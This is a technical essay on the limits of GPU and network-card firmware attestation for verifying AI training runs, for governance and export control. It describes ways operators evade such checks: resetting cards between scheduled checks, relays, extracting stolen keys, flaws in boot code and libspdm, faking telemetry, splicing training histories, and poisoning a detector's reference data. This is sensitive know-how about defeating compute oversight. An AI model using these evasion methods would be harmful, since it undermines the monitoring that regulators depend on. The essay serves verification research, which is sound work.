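A remote verifier can't easily tell whether the reset took place. A reset with the same firmware normally produces the same hashes and the same DICE key, and a standard measurement report doesn't have to include a count of resets. A TPM quote does include a reset count, but it covers only the TPM's own resets. An operator can reset one card into different firmware without restarting the server, and PCR 2 will still hold the measurement from the server's last start-up.

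Live updates can make the evidence out of date. NVIDIA's reset tool for its network cards, `mlxfwreset`, has a "live-patch" level that activates some updates while the driver and network link stay up. If the card doesn't measure the new code, it continues to report the old release. If it does, the measurement changes, but the DICE certificate, which dates from start-up, may still contain the old hash, and a strict verifier would then reject a genuine card. An owner should collect reports before a live update, after it and after a full reset, and use live updates only if the last two reports agree.

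Frequent checks can't reveal an exploit of running firmware, but they can catch a change of firmware at a reset, a swapped card or a newly revoked key. Their timing should be unpredictable. Suppose an operator runs an old, vulnerable release for a tenth of the time and switches back for scheduled checks. If the verifier makes 30 checks at random moments instead, the chance that they all miss the old release is

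$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04.$$

The verifier has to set a deadline shorter than the time a reset takes, or the operator will switch back to the good firmware release before answering. The calculation also assumes that the operator can't relay the request to a card that always runs that release.

Evidence can go out of date even with CC on. Kostal and colleagues state that their combined result describes the system only at the moment of collection, and that the operator must block later changes such as plugging in another GPU. The result also has a field for its purpose, which separates routine checks through the BMC from reports for CC. This prevents someone from presenting an ordinary inventory check as proof that a GPU was in CC mode.

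### How the H100 gets its signing key

A forger who has a device's signing key can fake its reports without a relay. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the H100's fuses during manufacture. This key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which the GPU uses to sign its reports. The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and firmware at start-up.

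Much of this process is undocumented. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 handles attestation, but according to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference, the FSP does. The identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's read-only boot code, although apparently only SEC2 can use the identity key. An NVIDIA engineer said that the GSP starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues couldn't observe the hand-off because it happens inside the chip. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell SEC2 can start the GSP instead.

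Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 attests, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for deciding whether a confidential virtual machine can trust the GPU, but assessing the risk of a GSP exploit requires more detail. The GSP's main firmware accepts a wide range of commands from the driver, and NVIDIA's development kit contains the encodings of 1,588 command types. Whether an attacker who controlled that firmware could get a false measurement signed depends on whether the signing processor reads the measurements from protected registers or accepts them from the GSP. NVIDIA hasn't published which it does.

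The study also examined the H100 with confidential computing (CC) on. The fused key is the same with CC off, but the software that requests and assembles a report may differ.

### Stolen keys

Chuang and colleagues got their Intel key by placing a probe between a memory module and the server's main board. The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value. The researchers recorded these values during a signing operation and worked out the key from the pattern. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their mostly second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000 and worked on a processor that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date.

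In response, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD plans no mitigation. An inspector can't dismiss these attacks as easily, because the owner of a data centre has the physical access they need.

The attack doesn't transfer directly to a GPU. An H100's memory is inside the chip package instead of on a removable module, and Gu and colleagues consider probing it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Chuang and colleagues used a genuine GPU's report and didn't extract a key from a GPU.

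In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues briefly disturbed the supply voltage of AMD server processors, which let them run their own code on the built-in security processor and extract its secrets. AMD's newer design derives the attestation key from the firmware version, much as DICE derives it from a hash. With the extracted secrets, they could compute valid keys for any firmware version. DICE would fail in the same way, because anyone with the chip secret $U$ can calculate the key for firmware that the device never loaded.

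If a device's fused secret is stolen, no firmware update can replace it, but the maker can revoke the device's certificate once someone discovers the theft. If two cards use the same key, that is a good reason for the verifier to report them. The risk is lower when the host is honest, because the attacker would also have to install a counterfeit card in the server to use the stolen key.

### Flaws in the root of trust

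An attacker may not need the key if the first code that runs on the device has a flaw. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the read-only boot code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. It let anyone who could connect a cable to the device run their own code before the chip checked any signatures. NVIDIA couldn't change the read-only code in chips already sold, so only later chips had the fix. A similar flaw in a GPU would let an attacker falsify a measurement at its source, and the owner's only full remedy would be to replace the hardware.

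Some devices don't check their firmware. *FAARM* (2025) describes an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, mostly found in phones and small boards, in which an attacker who controls the driver loads malicious firmware through the normal interface. The firmware can then read protected memory or quietly change the results of an AI model. *FAARM* proposes that code at the processor's most privileged level authenticate the firmware before it loads. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already check signatures on the firmware that the driver supplies.

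### Flaws in SPDM software and NVIDIA's fixes

The formal proofs of SPDM cover the protocol's messages but not the software that parses them. Many products use DMTF's reference library, libspdm. An SPDM device reports the time it needs for a cryptographic operation as an exponent of 2. Because of a flaw, CVE-2023-32690, libspdm accepted any exponent, including values of 64 and above, which are too large for the calculation. A malicious card could use this to corrupt the requester's timeout. DMTF added a check in version 2.3.3.

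That error was minor, but a worse one could let a malicious card take control of the host or BMC that requests its evidence. Administrators should therefore update the software that collects the evidence as promptly as the firmware it checks.

An NVIDIA security bulletin from early 2025 covers two flaws in the eight-GPU Hopper HGX boards. The first let an administrator of the server's BMC gain administrator rights on the board's management controller, which passes on signed GPU measurements. The second, in the GPU's flash firmware, let a tenant with ordinary GPU access put the GPU into a bad state by writing to an unsupported register.

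NVIDIA fixed both flaws with firmware updates. Going by the bulletin's descriptions, neither exposed a signing key. Someone who took over the management controller could withhold or redirect a request, but couldn't forge the GPU's signature. A tenant's write to the register wouldn't change the contents of the flash, so the firmware's hash would stay the same.

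## Does firmware evidence show what computation ran?

Firmware evidence almost never shows what computation ran. A GPU with genuine, current firmware runs whatever program its host sends, so a clean report is equally consistent with a declared training run, a secret one or an idle server. The evidence can still establish which chips an operator has and what condition they are in, and it can help show where they are.

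### What the reports cover

A GPU measures its firmware before it starts work on a training job. The job begins with an engineer's script, which calls a framework such as PyTorch. The framework calls libraries from CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs. These libraries choose or compile small GPU programs, called kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel), for tasks like multiplying two matrices. The driver sets up memory and command queues, the host copies in the kernels, data and weights, and the GPU starts running the kernels.

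| Layer | GPU report | Network card report |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses and hardware settings | Yes | Yes, often without a reference value |
| Firmware in flash | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware that the driver loads | Yes with CC on, unclear with CC off | Not applicable |
| Kernel driver on the host | No | No |
| CUDA libraries and framework | No | No |
| GPU programs | No | No |
| Training script and settings | No | No |
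| Training data | No | No |
| Weights and gradients | No | No |

One practical reason the measurements stop at the firmware is that NVIDIA has no reference values for a customer's private training script. Every card of a given model can run the same firmware release, so NVIDIA can publish one set of firmware reference values for everybody.

### The modified driver that passed

The forum user whose modified driver passed verification was studying Hopper GPUs in 2025. For an unrelated experiment, the user had changed NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside Linux. The user was surprised that the "driver" measurements still matched.

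According to the reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The modified module had passed the genuine firmware files to the GPU, which hashed them.

The user concluded that evidence from the CPU side would have to cover the driver, perhaps through Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture or dm-verity, which checks each block of a disk against a known hash. When confidential computing is on, the CPU's attestation can cover the virtual machine image that contains the driver, but when it is off, the nearest substitute is a TPM quote.

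The driver sits between the job and the GPU, so a modified driver could load a different GPU program from the one in the job log, or give monitoring tools false utilisation figures, without changing the GPU's signed report.

### Two training runs and one set of reports

Suppose an inspector is considering two hypotheses about a server with eight B200 GPUs and eight ConnectX-7 cards. Under $A$, the operator spent June fine-tuning a customer-service model, as declared. Under $B$, the operator spent June training a model to find security holes in software, which it had agreed not to do. Let $E$ be all the reports the inspector collected. Bayes' theorem gives

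$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The last fraction is the inspector's odds before seeing any reports. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the reports should change those odds.

Both runs use PyTorch, the same driver and the same firmware. The devices measured their firmware before either run began, so they return the same hashes in both cases. The nonces and signatures vary from report to report, but that variation comes from random numbers and not from the job. Therefore

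$$\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} = 1.$$

If the inspector thought $A$ nine times as likely as $B$ before seeing a report, the odds are still 9 to 1 afterwards. More reports don't change the odds. Sixteen devices that report daily for 30 days produce 480 reports, with a combined likelihood ratio of $1^{480} = 1$.

The ratio moves away from 1 when the two computations need different firmware or different devices. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would limit how many other chips they can connect to. Suppose future firmware enforces such a limit and run $B$ exceeds it, so the operator has to alter the firmware. Suppose also that the probability of a clean set of reports is 98% under $A$, since genuine cards sometimes fail, and 2% under $B$, since a relay or an exploit might succeed. The ratio is then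 49, and odds of 9 to 1 in favor of $A$ become 441 to 1.

A missing device can be just as informative. If the operator says that run $A$ used 64 GPUs but can produce signatures from only eight different keys, there is good reason to doubt the claim.

The opposite inference is much harder. Eight keys show that the operator has at least eight genuine GPUs, but not that it has no others. Suppose each GPU can do at most $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. The server can then do at most about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations in 30 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 240 times what the server can do in that time. An inspector who knew that the operator had only this server could therefore rule out such a run in June, but would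 have to learn that from sales records, a chip registry or a search of the building.

Firmware evidence gives one small clue about which computation ran. The firmware that comes with the driver reveals roughly which driver release the host used, and one run may need a newer release than the other. An operator can remove this clue by using the same release for everything.

### What a clean report rules out

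Firmware evidence is easy to collect. With reference values and a trustworthy path to the device, a verifier can use it to rule out a counterfeit card, altered firmware, a downgrade to a vulnerable release and, on devices that report it, an active debug mode. The verifier can also record which chips responded on a given day. Without this evidence, the verifier would have to rely on unsigned version strings for all of this.

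For an operator who trusts its own host, firmware evidence helps show whether a job ran as written. If an attacker had altered a network card's firmware before the card started, the report would normally contain a different hash. A clean report therefore favours the explanation that the job ran as written over the explanation that malicious firmware on the card changed the gradients. Unlike an outside inspector, the operator already knows which job it submitted, so it only needs to know whether a device interfered.

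Firmware checks would also be needed for stronger evidence, such as a signed record of the chip's work, because that record would be only as reliable as the firmware that writes it. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts its proposals for on-chip verification with secure boot, which can ensure that the chip runs the software that keeps the records.

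### Location and export controls

Enforcing some rules mainly requires identifying the chip. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and an enforcement agency wants to know whether a particular chip is still where the seller said it would go, regardless of what it is computing.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the US will have to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records of identity and location are used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. NVIDIA says it aims to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It first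 described the software as an optional tool for keeping GPUs healthy, which customers would install themselves.

A signature can help to locate a chip if the verifier also measures time. O'Gara and colleagues describe the method: a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, checks that the chip's own key signed the reply, and notes how long it took. If the whole exchange takes time $t$, the chip needs at least time $s$ to sign, and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip's distance $d$ satisfies

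$$d \le \frac{v\,(t - s)}{2}.$$

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 30 milliseconds from a chip that needs at least 20 to sign. That leaves at most 10 milliseconds for the signal to travel there and back. Signals in optical fibre travel 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, and get 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so either limit rules it out.

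The operator can't defeat this check by relaying the challenge to a distant chip that has the right key, because the extra journey adds delay, and delay can only make a chip look further away. A stolen key would defeat the check. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence judges location from server telemetry and communication delays. The result is much stronger if the GPU signs each timed challenge, because if the agent on the host answers instead, the delay shows only where the agent is. The service can't attest Hopper GPUs, so for an H100 the identity in the record may be only what the host reports.

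Congress may make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill in mid-November. The draft would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, had said the bill's tracking requirements might not be feasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them.

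Even a perfect location check doesn't show how a chip is used. A GPU in an approved building in Malaysia can train a model for a customer anywhere with an internet connection, so the US has separate rules on remote access.

### Why a dishonest operator can leave the firmware alone

An operator who wants to hide a training run has no reason to alter the firmware, because GPUs can train any model on NVIDIA's own firmware. Firmware attestation is good at detecting altered firmware, but an inspector could check every GPU in the building on every day of a forbidden run and find nothing wrong.

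With CC off, the host also controls everything that would distinguish one job from another. Gu and colleagues describe how, in CC mode, SEC2 can check signatures on commands from the confidential virtual machine, and the GPU's copy engines decrypt programs and data as they move into protected memory. With the mode off, the host's administrators can run $B$, write a log that describes $A$, and still pass every firmware check, so the firmware reports don't make the log more credible.

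Collecting the evidence could do harm if people misread it. Fleet Intelligence shows signed firmware results alongside utilisation figures that an agent on the host gathers. A manager or an official who sees a GPU's passed integrity check next to a graph of its activity could easily assume that the check also covers the graph.

### Hashing the job record into the nonce

A common suggestion is to tie the evidence to the job through the nonce. An SPDM nonce can hold any 32 bytes, the length of a SHA-256 hash. The operator could therefore write a job record $J$ listing the code, data, settings and starting weights, and have the GPU sign the hash of $J$ as the nonce.

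The operator knows $J$ in advance and could collect the signature weeks early, so the verifier should still contribute a random number. Before the run, it sends $r_1$, and the GPU signs a report with

$$N_1 = H(r_1 \,\|\, H(J)).$$

After the run, the verifier sends $r_2$, and the operator adds the final weights $W$:

$$N_2 = H(r_2 \,\|\, H(J) \,\|\, H(W)).$$

On a Blackwell server, the operator could compute the first nonce like this and pass it to `nvattest` with the `--nonce` option:

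```
JOB=$(sha256sum job.json | cut -d' ' -f1)
NONCE=$(printf '%s%s' "$R1" "$JOB" | sha256sum | cut -d' ' -f1)
```

Here `R1` is the verifier's random number in hexadecimal. For a run of 20 days, the timeline would be:

| Time | Event | What the verifier can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 09:00 | The verifier sends $r_1$ | – |
| Day 0, 09:02 | The operator returns $H(J)$ and a signed report | $J$ existed by 09:02. A genuine GPU signed between 09:00 and 09:02 and had loaded the listed firmware at its last start |
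| Days 0–20 | Something runs, or nothing does | Nothing |
| Day 20, 09:00 | The verifier sends $r_2$ | – |
| Day 20, 09:02 | The operator returns $H(W)$ and a second report | $W$ existed by 09:02. The same key signed again, with the same firmware hashes |

The operator can't rewrite the job record after day 0 or swap the weights after day 20. That is useful, but nothing connects the record to what the GPUs ran between those days. They may have run $J$, run something else while another cluster produced $W$, or split their time between $J$ and other work. The GPU signs any 32 bytes it receives, even the hash of an unrelated file.

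The operator could also switch firmware between the two reports, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that goes up on every clock cycle the device runs without the right firmware, so the second report would reveal the swap. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) finds that protection against such changes is affordable even on cheap embedded devices. A GPU with such a counter could show that its firmware stayed in place for the whole run, but the verifier still wouldn't know what the firmware had run.

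The GPU's signature is also unnecessary for showing when the operator committed to each hash. The operator could email $H(J)$ to the verifier on day 0 and $H(W)$ on day 20, and the verifier's own clock would establish both dates. The signature adds only proof that a genuine chip was available to sign at those times.

The hashes become much more useful if the verifier reruns part of the job. The operator saves a checkpoint every few hours and sends the verifier its hash at the time. The verifier later picks random segments between neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training in them on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results. If the operator invented 5% of the segments, the chance that 60 random reruns miss them all is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%.

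Baker and colleagues warn of attacks that random reruns can miss. An operator could join the histories of two different runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. With 1,000 segments, 60 reruns would find it just 6% of the time, and running a test that takes little compute on every segment would work better. An operator could also write a "training" script that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, and a rerun would reproduce those weights perfectly.

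A successful rerun shows that the declared code and data produce the declared weights, but not that the GPUs did nothing else. To check that, the verifier has to account for the GPUs' time. Eight GPUs provide 3,840 GPU-hours in 20 days, so if the declared job needs 2,500, the operator has to explain the other 1,340. Firmware evidence helps with this calculation by confirming that the eight chips are genuine and of the declared model.

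### Signed counters

A GPU's report would be better evidence of what computation ran if it included data that changes with the workload. The easiest data to add would be readings the GPU already produces. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine such readings, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic, sampled once a second through NVIDIA's management library. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

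Using these readings, the classifier flagged 98.9% of training samples and 3.06% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds of training by about 32 (its likelihood ratio). But if one GPU in 100 is secretly training, a flagged GPU has only about a 25% chance of being one of them, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

All of this assumes the readings are real. With CC off, they pass through software that the operator controls, and the operator can send readings recorded during inference no matter what the GPU is doing. The readings are equally likely under both hypotheses in that case, so the likelihood ratio falls back to 1. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a hardware key that signs them together with a nonce, and attested monitoring software. Existing firmware attestation could help with the first, but the other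 two would need new work.

Evaders who had studied the classifier's internals could disguise some runs. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of runs that used tactics new to it. Large runs were harder to hide, and it detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs spread over several GPUs, apparently because communication between the GPUs provided extra clues.

Under a stricter proposal, the chip would count its arithmetic operations and sign the total. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links. According to Ansari, engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces can reach them, so they would be weak against a determined operator. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as still requiring research and reports no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take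 four more years to become widespread.

A signed total of the computing done would support rules based on that amount, but it would not distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted run of the same size.

### Hashes of GPU programs

SPDM's existing running hash with a log is a suitable format for recording programs. Each time the host loaded a GPU program, the GPU would add the program's hash to this record. A training run and a weather simulation use different programs, so the record could distinguish them almost perfectly, but not two training runs that use the same programs on different data.

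A firmware update may not be enough to make the evidence show what computation ran. CUDA's software can queue work directly for some of the GPU's engines, as Gu and colleagues note, so a program probably doesn't have to pass through the GSP before it runs. *WarpGuard* (2026) is a research system that checks the path a program takes through its code on both the main processor and the GPU. Its design calls for a hash engine inside the GPU, but the current version relies on software tracing and keeps its records in ordinary GPU memory, where the program being checked can change them.

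PyTorch makes the task harder because it can generate GPU programs while a job runs. A verifier then has no list of expected hashes for these programs, and *WarpGuard* can't analyze them in advance. The verifier could perhaps rebuild them with a trusted compiler, but it would need the operator's code and exactly the same software versions.

Performance counters could in theory fingerprint the path through a program with less overhead. *HPCCFA* (2026) found that this worked on short stretches of code but failed on long ones dominated by loops, because too many different paths gave the same counts. This is a problem for verifying training, which consists mostly of loops.

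### Receipts for computation and data

Hardware can distinguish two runs by their data only if it records the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" for each AI chip. This processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, listing the number of operations used to produce it and, if required, hashes of the data. An auditor could follow the receipts back to the random starting weights and add up the computation used to produce the finished model.

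An operator could try to hide earlier work by feeding its results in as ordinary training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore adds the hash and size of outside data to the log. The log stays small, at roughly 30 MB for a million sources. The auditor would still have to ask what each outside file was and where it came from.

An operator could also withhold records. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which a chip's system software would sign a certificate for each workload, and a protected counter would track how many it had signed. If the counter reads 57 and the operator provides 56 certificates, the inspector knows that one is missing. The chips would also have to check each other, because one chip without the required software could exchange data with the rest and leave no record.

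Network cards could provide a second source of evidence about the job, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a card or switch can monitor only the devices directly connected to it. At 100 GB per second, a full copy of the traffic would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so a monitoring device would have to take samples. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to confirm from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

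As of early December 2026, no GPU or network card on the market is known to sign counters of its work, hashes of the programs it ran or receipts for its data. Fleet Intelligence collects both attestation evidence and activity data, but the GPU signs only the attestation evidence.

### Measuring the work from outside

An inspector can measure a chip's power draw instead of relying on the chip itself. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of an H200 and distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise from the optimiser update, the moment in each training step when the GPU changes the model's weights.

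Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on declared work. A probe clamped to the supply of an H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was inference and idling, and the detector raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling either. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, after a median of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

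This is evidence about the computation that the operator can't forge from the host. But Kimpson tested only one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, and didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector. If the declared work is itself training, the inspector has to tell one training run from another, a harder task that the experiment didn't attempt.

The reference recording is also open to attack. The detector's threshold came from 340 five-second samples of declared work. Adding 18 samples of training to them made the detector miss every sample of a training run that shared the GPU with inference. A test on ordinary training would not have warned the verifier, because the detector still caught more than 99% of it.

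*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs of activity in the GPU's timing and memory behaviour when the inspector trusts neither the host nor the device. These signals are statistical, and they show that a GPU is busy more readily than they show what it is computing.

Firmware reports could modestly support an external probe. A new firmware release might change how a GPU manages its power, which could make an old reference recording misleading. If the report shows the same release as when the recording was made, the inspector can rule out a firmware update as an innocent explanation for an alarm.
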